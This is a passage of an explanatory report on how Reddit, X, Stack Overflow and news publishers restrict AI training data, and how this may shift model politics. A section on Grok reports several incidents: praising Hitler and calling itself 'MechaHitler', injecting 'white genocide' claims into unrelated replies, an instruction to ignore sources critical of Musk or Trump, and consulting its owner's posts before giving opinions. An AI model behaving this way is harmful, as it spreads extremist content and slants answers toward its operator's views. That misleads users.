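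X's state-law claims about the copying and sale of posts failed because Alsup held that federal copyright law overrides them, a problem that would be harder to fix. X's users own the copyright in their posts and give X a non-exclusive licence, which does not let X stop others from copying them. In Alsup's view, X was using state law to give itself that right anyway, which would have let it block copying that the writers welcomed or that copyright law permits as fair use, and keep the money from selling access.

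The ruling is in some tension with the one Reddit won against Anthropic in March 2026. Judge Thompson looked for an extra element in each of Reddit's claims, whereas Alsup asked whether enforcing X's claims would obstruct the purposes of copyright law. A claim with an extra element can still fail Alsup's test, and Anthropic can presumably argue this in state court.

Alsup later let X bring narrower claims, chiefly about the burden that scraping put on its servers. By then X had lost a suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had scraped posts for its research, partly because X could not show the kind of damage its claims required. From 15 November 2024, X's terms fixed the damages in advance. Anyone who breaks the terms to view more than a million posts in 24 hours owes $15,000 per million. The Knight Institute (2024), which defends free speech, linked the new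 clause to the lost suit and warned that it would stifle independent research.

The clause is still in the terms that took effect on 9 October 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' contracts. The fixed sum works out at 1.5 cents a post, three times the API price. The clause might solve the problem of proving damage, but Alsup's objection still applies because X doesn't own the posts. A scraper could also avoid the fixed sum by staying under a million posts a day, though it would still be breaking the terms.

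### What xAI may do with the posts

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and launched Grok that November, at first only for X's paying subscribers, according to Quartz. The two companies were legally separate until March 2025, when xAI bought X for $33 billion in shares. According to Fortune (2026), Musk said their futures were "intertwined" and listed data first among the things the merger would combine. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. X and Grok are now part of a division called SpaceXAI, according to ProPakistani's *Elon Musk's xAI Officially Rebrands as SpaceXAI*.

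Under X's terms, users license their text for "training of our machine learning and artificial intelligence models" and receive only use of the site in return. *Twitter/X will now allow third parties to train AI models* (Morris, 2024) reported that X changed its privacy policy in October 2024 so that outside "collaborators" could also train on users' data. No deal on the scale of Reddit's with Google has become public, and the ban of June 2025 suggests that X now sees more value in keeping the text for Grok.

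Users can keep their posts out of training by turning off a setting that X introduced in May 2024. The setting was on by default, so anyone who objected had to find it, according to Silicon Republic's *DPC says X has paused processing EU user data after court order* (2024). The number of users who turned it off is unknown. If people who distrust Musk did so more often than others, the posts that remain for training lean further towards Musk's admirers than the site as a whole does.

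Grok still trains on American users' posts by default, even with a 2022 privacy order in force, according to Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026). In June 2026 X asked the Federal Trade Commission to end the order, arguing that it obstructs the company's AI work.

European users got more protection, because X's European business is based in Dublin and falls under Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission. In August 2024 the regulator made an urgent application to the High Court, and X agreed to suspend its use for Grok of public European posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August that year (Data Protection Commission, *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data*, 2024). In September X made the undertaking permanent and the court struck out the case (Law Society of Ireland, *DPC welcomes end of AI action against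 X*, 2024).

The undertaking, as the regulator worded it, covered twelve weeks of processing and did not settle whether X could lawfully train on Europeans' posts at all. The following April, the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into whether X had a legal basis for using public posts to train Grok and had been open with users about it. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it was still gathering information at the end of that year. It has published no decision since.

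A newer dispute concerns text that people never posted publicly. In November 2026 X confirmed that it had stopped training on information its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people while working for users, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*. On 4 December Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced that several companies, which it did not name, had dropped plans to train on private messages accessed through such agents (*DPC statement on AI agents*, 2026).

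### Who writes on X now

Pew found that 23% of American adults used Twitter in 2021 and 21% used X in 2025. The political mix of users changed much more. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to use the site in Pew's 2023 survey, but by 2025 Republicans were slightly more likely to use it.

The change is much larger among people who post, who supply the training text. In *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (2025), Petter Törnberg compared two waves of the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. The partisan balance of posting on X shifted nearly 50 percentage points from Democrats towards Republicans, the largest shift on any platform in the study.

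A collection of tweets that ends in 2022 and one that xAI refreshes daily therefore come from politically different groups of writers, even though both are "X data". Neither group is representative of the public. Pew calculated in 2021 that the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter wrote 97% of all tweets by American adults. Grok also posts its replies on X, so xAI must filter them out or train Grok partly on its own output.

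Surveys are the best evidence because X's rules make it difficult for researchers to directly measure the political composition of the posts available to Grok. The API rules forbid them to infer individual users' political beliefs or to calculate totals such as the number of posts per day. European law obliges X to give some researchers access, but X (2025) limits them to studying "systemic risks" in the European Union.

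### Whether Grok's views come from X posts

xAI can influence Grok's political answers in pretraining, in post-training, through system instructions (text that the company places ahead of each conversation) and through the posts that Grok retrieves while answering. Only pretraining and post-training change the model itself.

xAI's disclosures about pretraining give little support to the idea that X posts are the source of Grok's politics. According to X's help page, xAI did not pretrain the first Grok on X posts, yet the model scored left of centre on a political orientation test that the researcher David Rozado gave it in December 2023. Musk blamed the internet text it had learned from, which he said was "overrun with woke nonsense". For Grok 4, released in July 2025, xAI listed its training data as public internet data, data from third parties, users and contractors, and text it had generated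 itself, but gave no figure for X posts. Musk had said in June that xAI would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and retrain on the result. If xAI did so, Grok's training text became even less closely tied to what people wrote on X or elsewhere.

During post-training, workers xAI calls tutors write and grade example answers. Business Insider reported in February 2025 that xAI had instructed them in internal documents to watch for "woke ideology". xAI says it aims to build a model that seeks the truth, and on that view the tutors are removing a slant that came from the web, while critics think they are adding one. Either way, the change in slant would come from a few hundred employees' grading, regardless of what X's users think.

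The best-documented episodes involve Grok's instructions. In February 2025 users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without approval, and xAI reversed it. In May Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions, and began publishing them. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist who tested Grok at the time, told the Associated Press that it gave that answer whatever people asked, as though someone had hard-coded it. A view learned from millions of posts would be very unlikely to appear so suddenly in unrelated conversations.

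X posts played a part in the worst incident, on 8 July 2025, when Grok's account on X praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said that an update, live for 16 hours, had added instructions to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to fear offending the politically correct. Grok had then echoed extremist posts in the same threads. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI stressed that the fault was separate from the underlying model, which fits the behaviour stopping when the instructions changed. But instructions can only draw out what a model can already write, so xAI's explanation does not rule out the training data as a partial cause.

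Days later, users asked the newly released Grok 4 whom it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and it searched X for Musk's posts before answering. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this and found nothing in Grok's instructions that told it to search for them. Willison guessed that Grok had identified Musk as xAI's owner and so looked up his opinion. xAI gave much the same explanation and changed the instructions to discourage such searches. Musk's posts influenced the answer through retrieval, but anyone testing Grok with search switched on could have mistaken this for an effect of training. The news articles that Grok retrieves could mislead a tester in the same way.

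Audits from 2025 do not show a model that simply took on the politics of X. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models* (2025), by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, more than 10,000 Americans judged answers from 24 models. They saw nearly all of the models as left-leaning, and rated only OpenAI's as further left than xAI's. In July 2025 the testing company Promptfoo put 2,500 political statements to Grok 4 and several rivals. Grok was to the right of the others but still left of centre, and it gave more extreme answers in both directions.

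The New York Times put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok and reported in September 2025 that, by 11 July, the answers had moved right on more than half of them, mostly on government and the economy, and left on about a third, mostly on social issues. Much of this shift happened within weeks, while xAI was editing Grok's instructions, so it could have happened without new training text.

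In November 2025 Anthropic, a competitor, published a different kind of test, which gave models paired requests from opposite political sides and checked whether both got equally good help. Grok 4 scored 96%, about the same as Anthropic's own models. This result does not contradict the others, because a model can treat both sides' requests fairly and still lean one way when asked for its opinion.

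To tell these influences apart, researchers would need two base models that differ only in whether their pretraining data included X posts, and would need to test both without instructions or search. The first Grok base model, which xAI released for anyone to download in March 2024, may be one of the two, since it was trained on no X posts, according to X. xAI has not released a matching model trained with them. Outside researchers have trained other models on low-quality X posts and measured the effect, but they don't know which posts xAI uses or how heavily it weights them.

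## Stack Overflow: restricted data and a shrinking community

Stack Overflow is a site where programmers ask and answer questions and vote on the answers. Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky opened it in 2008, and it grew into Stack Exchange, a network of about 180 question-and-answer boards on subjects from mathematics to religion. Unlike Reddit and X, it published its users' writing under an open licence and encouraged people to copy it. Since 2023 the company has tried to stop AI developers from using its free copies of this writing, while its users have almost stopped asking questions.

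### An archive anyone could copy

Contributors to Stack Exchange keep the copyright in their posts but release them under a Creative Commons licence called CC BY-SA. The licence lets anyone copy and adapt the text, even for profit, as long as they credit the writer and share any adaptation on the same terms.

The company also made the copying easy by publishing the network's posts, starting in 2009, as a bulk download known as the data dump. Stack Overflow (2009) asked anyone who republished the text to link to the original question and to the profiles of everyone who took part. When Spolsky opened the network to subjects beyond programming, he wrote in Joel on Software's *Stack Exchange 2.0* (2010) that the public, rather than individuals or businesses, would own the new boards' content. The downloads moved to the Internet Archive in 2014, and Stack Overflow described them in *Stack Exchange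 Creative Commons data now hosted by the Internet Archive* (2014) as part of its commitment to the licence.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* that Stack Exchange text was included in both The Pile, an open corpus, and the training data for Meta's first LLaMA model. According to Meta's paper on LLaMA, this text made up 2% of the training mix and came from the network's 28 largest sites.

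### The missing download and the strike

On 28 March 2023, Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told a database engineer to stop uploading the site's data files to the Internet Archive. The engineer, who posts as AMtwo, later published the conversation. Chandrasekar asked whether the company knew who was downloading the files. It did not, because the Archive doesn't require a login. AMtwo warned that users would notice a missing file and advised the company to explain the decision to them first. The company had still told users nothing six weeks later, when it laid off AMtwo and 57 others.

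In April Chandrasekar announced that large AI developers would have to pay for training data. He wanted to charge only companies building language models "for big, commercial purposes", according to the Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Will Charge AI Giants For Training Data* (2023).

The network's volunteer moderators went on strike in June because the company had told them to stop removing most posts they suspected a chatbot had written. In an open letter, they called this "a near-total prohibition on moderating AI-generated content", as Gizmodo's *Stack Overflow Moderators Stop Work in Protest of Lax AI-Generated Content Guidelines* reported. That same week, users noticed the quarterly download was missing. The chief technology officer, Jody Bailey, confirmed that the company had stopped it to keep AI companies from misusing the data, and the strikers added its return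 to their demands. By then 113 of the network's 538 moderators had signed the letter, according to DevClass (2023).

The company agreed within days to restore the download, saying it had only meant to pause it, and uploaded the missing file by 16 June. It also said it would keep working on "guardrails" for large AI companies. The strike ended on 2 August.

### Paid licences and conditions on the free copy

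Stack Overflow announced a deal with Google in February 2024 and another with OpenAI that May. It published no price for either. Some users responded to the OpenAI deal by deleting their answers or replacing them with protest messages, and the company suspended their accounts. ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit* reported that the company justified this by saying contributors license their posts to it "perpetually and irrevocably". Chandrasekar put the number of protesters in the "low hundreds". The deletions probably could not have kept the answers out of training, since copies downloaded over the previous fifteen years were already in circulation.

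In July 2024 the company ended its uploads to the Internet Archive. Users must now log in and download each board separately. They must also agree to use the file only for "projects that do not include training a large language model", according to heise online's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI* (2024). Anyone who passes it on for such training may lose access to later files. An earlier version of the terms also prohibited commercial use and redistribution, according to Archive Team's *Stack Exchange*. In Stack Exchange's *Timeline for Announcing a change to the data-dump process*, one moderator who had seen previous drafts said the result hindered access more than it blocked it.

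Volunteers immediately got around the restriction. They download the data for each board, combine it and publish the whole set as a torrent. *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31*, hosted on the Internet Archive, warns that the company began adding watermarks or junk data to its files in June 2025, although the December files appeared to be clean. A model trained on an affected file without filtering would learn partly from invented posts.

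Stack Overflow now sells its archive under the name Stack Data Licensing, which it advertises in *A look back before we look forward* (2026) as "decades of verified, technical knowledge". In late 2025, anyone downloading the archive for free still had to promise not to train a language model on it, according to a Stack Exchange help page.

### Can a platform restrict text its contributors licensed openly?

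Chandrasekar's main argument is that training language models on Stack Overflow's text breaks the site's terms, as *Reddit and Stack Overflow Ask AI Devs to Pay for Data* reports. The licence requires users of the text to name its writers, and a model trained on thousands of answers doesn't name them. He also argues that the company needs payment to keep investing in the community that wrote the answers.

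The argument about credit works only if developers need the licence, because they can ignore its conditions if training is fair use under American law. Chandrasekar says training is not fair use when companies charge for the resulting products. But crediting individual writers is just as difficult when a model is trained under a paid contract, so paying Stack Overflow doesn't solve the problem he describes.

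Critics object that the company is itself breaking the licence. CC BY-SA allows commercial use and forbids anyone who passes on the text from adding restrictions, and requiring a promise not to train a model looks like an added restriction. AMtwo predicted that the company would lose in court if it tried to stop commercial use. Many contributors also consider the company hypocritical. One long-standing member, quoted by heise online, complained that it was still selling the data for generative AI and only wanted to stop AI companies from getting it for free.

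There is a reasonable case that the company is not breaking the licence. As a user pointed out in another Stack Exchange discussion of the change, CC BY-SA does not require anyone to distribute the text, only to keep the same licence if they do. The company could presumably stop the downloads altogether, and the only penalty it threatens is refusing to supply future files.

Stack Overflow has a stronger case for refusing to supply a file than for restricting how people use it. On Judge Alsup's reasoning, the company would have an even weaker claim than X to block copying, because its contributors expressly allowed copying. The condition also binds only people who accept it, and someone who downloads the volunteers' torrent has not. The restriction probably deters universities and cautious companies more than it deters the large developers Chandrasekar wanted to charge.

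### How far the questions have fallen

The company's licensing plans depend on people continuing to write. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these totals from the site's public database.

| Period | New questions on Stack Overflow |
|---|---|
| 2016, the busiest year | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
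| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January–July 2026 | 12,322 |

Stack Overflow received 969 questions in September 2026, the latest complete month, according to *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026). It received 109,120 in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and about 207,000 in March 2014, its highest month on record.

Recent monthly figures are not exact. The database leaves out deleted questions, so counts can shrink over time. This could explain why Cornelißen found 1,175 questions for July where PPC Land had earlier found 1,442. But deletions cannot explain the difference for June, when Cornelißen's later count was higher, at 1,705 instead of 1,076. The scale of the fall is the same with either source's counts.

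Stack Overflow replied to the headlines on 29 October in a post that Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes at length. The company's head of community argued that people now reach the same knowledge by other routes, including AI assistants trained on it. In the company's 2026 survey, 64% of developers said they visited less often for simple questions. The argument is fair for old answers but leaves open where new ones will come from. The company has also opened a site where AI agents exchange solutions, which would add machine-written text to the archive.

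### How much of the fall ChatGPT caused

The number of questions on Stack Overflow had nearly halved between the 2014 peak and ChatGPT's release, so a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute too much of the decline to ChatGPT. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites whose users had less reason or less opportunity to switch to ChatGPT. They chose the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese equivalent, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, and two mathematics boards because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics.

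They counted posts, meaning questions and answers together, for each site *p* and week *t* from January 2022 to May 2023, and fitted the model

log(Postsₚₜ) = αₚ + λₜ + β·Treatedₚₜ + εₚₜ

αₚ accounts for each site's usual size, and λₜ accounts for anything that affected all five sites in the same week, such as a holiday. Treatedₚₜ is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so β measures how much further Stack Overflow fell than the others. The estimate of β was −0.163, or an average drop of 15% over the six months. The gap widened as more people took up ChatGPT, and reached about 25% by the end of April 2023.

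The method assumes that activity on the five sites would have kept moving together without ChatGPT. It had done so before ChatGPT's release, and the result held without the Russian and Chinese sites, where some people used ChatGPT through VPNs. Any such use would make the estimated drop too small. The data end days before the moderators' strike and well before the licences, so neither can explain the drop. The estimated drop for questions alone was smaller, about 10%, and only marginally significant.

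*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) compared activity on Stack Overflow with activity a year earlier and also found a marked fall in questions. It found no fall in Reddit's programming communities, and suggests that people go there partly for company, which a chatbot replaces less well.

Neither study establishes how much of the 99% fall since November 2022 is due to AI. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ended their analysis in May 2023 because chatbots soon spread to Russia and China and improved at mathematics, which made the comparison unreliable. In *Questions Humans Still Ask*, Poleg argues that AI cannot be the only cause, given the earlier decline, the strike and the policy changes. Many users blame the practice of closing beginners' questions as duplicates or leaving them unanswered. That practice is much older than ChatGPT,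 though, and the site still received 1.3 million questions in 2022. The practice may explain why people were so ready to leave once they had an alternative.

Researchers disagree about who left. Burtch and colleagues found that the people still asking questions had older accounts, which suggests that newcomers left first. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts by first-time users fell only about 8%, compared with roughly 22% for users with between 1 and 100 earlier posts. A University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors found that the most highly rated were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Part of the disagreement may be because Burtch and colleagues studied people who ask questions, while experts mostly answer them.

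The questions still being asked on Stack Overflow are harder. Han and colleagues had an AI model grade a sample of questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. But the site now gets so many fewer questions that, if those proportions held across all of it, advanced questions fell from about 16,000 a month to little more than 2,000.

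### Text that nobody writes

A post that Reddit or X withholds still exists, so a developer can buy it, scrape it or win the right to use it in court, and the platform's own partners may already be training on it. But when a programmer asks a chatbot instead of posting on Stack Overflow, no public text is created for a developer to license. Developers can give old answers more weight in training, but those answers contain only what people knew when they wrote them.

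Chatbot companies' logs hold some of the exchange that Stack Overflow has lost. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that this gives the owners of popular models an advantage over new competitors, who have only the shrinking public record. Chat logs are also a poorer record of disagreement, because nobody else is there to object in a private chat. On Stack Overflow, as Cornelißen observes, readers could see the objections, the votes and the later comment that a solution no longer worked.

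The same thing may be happening on GitHub, where programmers share and review code. *Coding Alone?* found a weakening link between how much developers produce and how much they take part in public review and discussion.

### What this means for contested questions

Most of Stack Overflow has little bearing on a model's politics. The wider Stack Exchange network has boards on politics, philosophy and several religions, and one called Skeptics where users check disputed claims, but they are small. Politics, Philosophy and Skeptics each hold roughly 10,000 to 25,000 questions. Even ten boards with 40,000 questions each would total less than 2% of the 24 million on Stack Overflow. Meta used only the 28 largest boards to train LLaMA, which probably excluded most of these smaller ones.

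These boards also discourage plain statements of opinion. Moderators and experienced users close questions that invite them, and users on Skeptics expect answers to cite evidence. If such writing becomes scarce, models might train on fewer examples of people weighing evidence in public. That would be more likely to affect a model's confidence than its stance on any policy. Nobody has measured whether this happens, and the boards are small, so a large effect is unlikely.

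The decline of Stack Overflow matters more as a warning about larger forums, though they may be less vulnerable to chatbots. Programmers left because a chatbot could fix their code, whereas people who argue about immigration usually want to persuade or to be heard. Burtch and colleagues' finding that Reddit's communities held up is consistent with this difference, but their data end in March 2023. Reddit has since warned of a decline in daily users. If that also reduces posting, its licences will cover less new argument each year.

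## News publishers: which outlets block AI crawlers and which do not

Newspapers and broadcasters own the copyright in most of what they publish, whereas users own what they post on Reddit, X and Stack Overflow. Publishers can therefore sue AI developers for copyright infringement, as well as block their crawlers or sell them licences. Each platform set one policy for everything its users wrote, but thousands of news outlets have set their own, and these policies differ with the outlets' reliability and politics.

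Many large news outlets blocked OpenAI's crawlers within months of learning how. By the end of 2023, 48% of the top news sites in ten countries had done so, according to a Reuters Institute count that Lawenda cites. News sites that were among the largest sources of tokens in major corpora restricted 3% of their tokens in April 2023 and 45% a year later, according to *Web Data Increasingly Off Limits*, a summary of Longpre and colleagues' audit.

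Most of the biggest news outlets now block at least one AI crawler. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that in January, 79% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites blocked at least one training crawler and 71% blocked at least one retrieval crawler. The BBC, the New York Times, the Telegraph and the Daily Mail blocked all 11 crawlers checked, while Fox News, GB News, Politico and the Independent allowed all 11. Politics alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Telegraph and the Daily Mail, which blocked every crawler, are conservative papers, and the Independent, which allowed them all, is not.

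### Reliable and unreliable outlets

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues set out to include the small and disreputable sites that lists of leading sites leave out. They used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), whose reviewers judge outlets' political leaning and factual accuracy. The reputable group had 3,369 sites that MBFC rated high for accuracy and credibility and either placed at or near the political centre or labelled pro-science. The misinformation group had 710 sites with low ratings that MBFC labelled questionable, conspiratorial or pseudoscientific.

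The team checked each site's robots.txt for rules against 63 AI crawlers. Among sites that had a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones and 9.1% of the misinformation ones completely barred at least one of these crawlers. In archived copies, the share for reputable sites rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% in January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025. The share for misinformation sites rose from 4.6% to 9.2% over the same period.

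These figures may overstate the difference in what crawlers can collect. When the team requested the sites' home pages under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites refused. Under an older Anthropic name, 18.0% and 10.2% refused. Of the 56 misinformation sites that refused requests under both names, only one also barred both in robots.txt. The team did not run this test with OpenAI's crawlers.

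*Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons* (Zhu, 2026), a larger study of 9,611 news and media publishers, found a similar gap. It reports that 47% of outlets rated high for factual accuracy restrict at least one AI crawler, compared with 8% of those rated low. Zhu also compared restrictions on training and search crawlers run by the same company. The share of outlets restricting the training crawler was higher than the share restricting the search crawler by 18 percentage points among highly rated outlets and by 4 points among low-rated ones.

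Zhu found that publishers began restricting training crawlers more than search crawlers when OpenAI named GPTBot, which gave them an obvious training crawler to block. The gap narrowed after Cloudflare introduced its one-click blocking tool in July 2024, as restrictions on search crawlers caught up. Some publishers may therefore block search crawlers because the tool made it easy, without considering search separately.

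Many large publishers still treat AI training crawlers differently from search crawlers. FT Strategies, the Financial Times's consulting arm, examined the robots.txt files of 70 large publishers on 14 July 2026 for its analysis *robots.txt as strategic intent*. Of these, 39 fully blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, but only 16 fully blocked OpenAI's search crawler. All 70 allowed Googlebot at least some access, but 33 used Google-Extended to refuse Google permission to train on their text. FT Strategies chose the 70 to show a range of practices, so these proportions do not describe the whole industry.

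### Left, right and centre

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the robots.txt files of 3,668 outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. They found that 58.0% of neutral outlets, 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning outlets barred GPTBot. Among outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% barred it, compared with 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low.

They then repeated the comparison with a measure of leaning that does not depend on MBFC's judgement. Earlier researchers had matched half a million Twitter accounts to American voter records and recorded which websites the registered Democrats and Republicans shared. Each site's score runs from −1 (shared only by Democrats) to +1 (shared only by Republicans). Bouchaud and Ramaciotti called a site hyperpartisan if its score was at least 0.5 in either direction, meaning one party's voters were at least three times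 as likely to share it as the other's. Among about 15,200 sites, 18.5% of the balanced ones blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of hyperpartisan left sites and 7.0% of hyperpartisan right sites.

The gap between balanced and skewed sites appeared only once publishers had a reason to care about AI training. In September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, 2.6% of balanced sites and 3.0% of skewed ones barred Common Crawl's crawler. By 2025, balanced sites were also more likely than skewed ones to bar that crawler. The gap therefore does not simply reflect a long-standing habit among balanced sites of blocking crawlers.

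Both measures show outlets in the political centre blocking most, but only the MBFC ratings show the left blocking more than the right. This may be partly because MBFC places far more outlets on the extreme right than on the extreme left. Of the 8,082 outlets studied in *LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026), MBFC rated 495 extreme right and only 10 extreme left. A right-leaning group drawn from these ratings can therefore include many fringe sites, which rarely block crawlers whatever their politics, while the left-leaning group consists mostly of ordinary partisan publications.

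MBFC's factual ratings are also hard to separate from an outlet's size and professionalism. Its reviewers mark outlets down for poor sourcing and lack of transparency as well as for failed fact checks, and a large newsroom with editors and a corrections page will usually do better on all of these. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings rest on human judgement and concentrate on English-language outlets. Even if MBFC misjudges a particular outlet's politics, the broad pattern is still credible, because the Twitter measure also finds less blocking away from the political centre. The factual ratings have no comparable check, and most studies of reliability use them, so agreement between those studies is weaker evidence than it would be if each used different ratings.

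### Why the percentages differ

The published rates range from under 20% to 60% even for the groups that block most, mainly because the studies counted different things.

| Study | Sites compared | What counts as blocking | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | Reputable and misinformation sites that have a robots.txt | A complete bar on any of 63 AI crawlers | 60.0% and 9.1% |
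| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, MBFC ratings | Neutral, left-leaning and right-leaning news outlets | A bar on GPTBot | 58.0%, 19.6% and 4.1% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, Twitter sharing | Balanced, hyperpartisan left and hyperpartisan right sites | A bar on GPTBot | 18.5%, 7.3% and 7.0% |
| Zhu | News and media publishers rated high and low for accuracy | A restriction on any AI crawler | 47% and 8% |

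A site that blocks only one obscure crawler counts as blocking if the test is whether it blocks any of 63 crawlers, but not if the test is whether it blocks GPTBot. Leaving out sites that have no robots.txt also raises the rate, especially for misinformation sites, about a quarter of which have none. If Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues had counted every working site, their rates would have been about 58% for reputable sites and 7% for misinformation sites.

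The studies agree well when they use the same test. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 52.5% of their reputable sites and 4.8% of their misinformation sites barred GPTBot specifically in May 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found rates of 55.4% for outlets with high factual ratings and 3.7% for those with low ratings. Zhu's 47% is lower despite a looser test, probably because a sample of 9,611 includes more small publishers. The Twitter-based sample also includes sites other than news, which lowers its rates because most other kinds of site block less. For example, only 4% of shopping sites bar GPTBot.

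These rates all count sites, so a local weekly counts as much as a national newspaper with millions of archived articles. They are good evidence that the sites restricted their text, the first step towards a change in a model's answers, but they do not directly measure how much text a corpus loses.

### From blocking rates to shares of a corpus

Simple arithmetic gives a sense of how much the mix could change. If group *i* starts with a share sᵢ of the news text, and a fraction bᵢ of that text disappears because its publishers block crawlers, the group's new share is

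new shareᵢ = sᵢ(1 − bᵢ) / Σⱼ sⱼ(1 − bⱼ)

Suppose neutral outlets supply 50% of the news text in a corpus, and left-leaning and right-leaning outlets supply 25% each. These starting shares are invented for the example. With Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's MBFC-based rates, the amounts left are

- neutral: 0.50 × 0.420 = 0.210
- left: 0.25 × 0.804 = 0.201
- right: 0.25 × 0.959 = 0.240

These amounts add up to 0.651, so about 35% of the news text is gone. Dividing each amount by the total gives new shares of about 32%, 31% and 37%, which makes right-leaning outlets the largest group even though they published nothing extra.

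This is an upper-end illustration because it assumes that every collector obeys robots.txt, that nobody has old copies or licences, and that the developer does not give more weight to the remaining neutral text. Relaxing one of these assumptions or using the Twitter-based rates changes the result substantially.

| Assumptions | Neutral or balanced | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 50% | 25% | 25% |
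| MBFC-based rates, all of the blockers' text lost | 32% | 31% | 37% |
| MBFC-based rates, half of the blockers' text kept in old copies | 43% | 27% | 30% |
| Twitter-based rates, all of the blockers' text lost | 47% | 27% | 27% |

The last row is almost the same as the first and shows no advantage for either side (its figures add up to 101% because of rounding). The estimates could instead be too low, because they assume that all outlets publish the same amount. Outlets that block crawlers probably publish more than those that don't, in which case blocking removes a larger share of each group's text than of its sites.

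News is also only part of a corpus. Suppose it supplies 10% of all tokens before the blocking in the worked example, and the rest of the corpus stays the same. Neutral news then falls from 5% of the corpus to about 2.2%, while right-leaning news stays at about 2.5%. Whether that matters depends on how much a model's answers about politics come from news rather than from the rest of the corpus.

If the 4.8% of misinformation sites and 52.5% of reputable sites that bar GPTBot all drop out, and the sites in each group are of similar size, the ratio of misinformation text to reputable text rises by a factor of (1 − 0.048) / (1 − 0.525), or about 2, whatever the starting shares. In FineWeb, a corpus filtered from Common Crawl, hyperpartisan text has grown by much less than a factor of 2.

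### Why reliable outlets block more often

Size explains part of the gap. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 25.2% of the thousand most visited websites of all kinds barred GPTBot, compared with about a tenth of the top million. In the five countries Lawenda studied, sites on a popularity list opted out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as unranked sites. This difference remained after Lawenda accounted for country and software platform. Popular sites have more staff to maintain a robots.txt, but they may also have text that developers want more, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of resources.

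Misinformation sites follow the same pattern to some extent. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found 14 working misinformation sites among the 10,000 most popular websites. Four of them restricted AI crawlers in robots.txt, a higher proportion than among misinformation sites generally. Fourteen sites are too few to show whether reputable and misinformation outlets of equal size would block at the same rate. The team concluded that popularity alone does not explain the gap between the two groups, because the popularity rankings of the reputable and misinformation sites that blocked AI crawlers diverged below about the top 10,000.

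Ownership may also matter, but these studies count websites, not owners. The three sites that barred the most crawlers, 54 each, were the *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette*, its northwest Arkansas edition and the *Chattanooga Times Free Press*, all owned by WEHCO Media. Many American local papers belong to chains, and one decision at a chain's head office can add dozens of sites to the blocking total. If chains own a larger share of the neutral outlets than of the partisan ones, the gap in blocking between the two groups reflects fewer separate decisions than the sample sizes suggest.

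Dependence on subscriptions may explain why some outlets block AI crawlers, because a reader who gets the substance of an article from a chatbot has less reason to pay for it. Newspapers block more than other media. Zhou and colleagues found that they made up 26% of the outlets sampled but between 47% and 96% of those blocking each AI company's retrieval service. However, some outlets that don't rely mainly on subscriptions also block everything, including the BBC, which is funded mainly by a licence fee, and Metro and HuffPost, which rely on advertising. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues left the effect of business models to future work, and nobody has yet compared subscription outlets with free ones of similar size and quality.

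Publishers mostly explain blocking in terms of payment. Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who runs search strategy at the Telegraph, said publishers block "because there's almost no value exchange", as chatbots send few readers and their makers will not pay. Anthony Katsur, head of the advertising standards body IAB Tech Lab, urged publishers to block crawlers to create scarcity, because he thought no market for their text would form without it. If this explanation is right, outlets block when they have original reporting they hope to sell. Sites that mostly rewrite other people's stories have little to sell, and those that exist to promote a cause may be content with free distribution.

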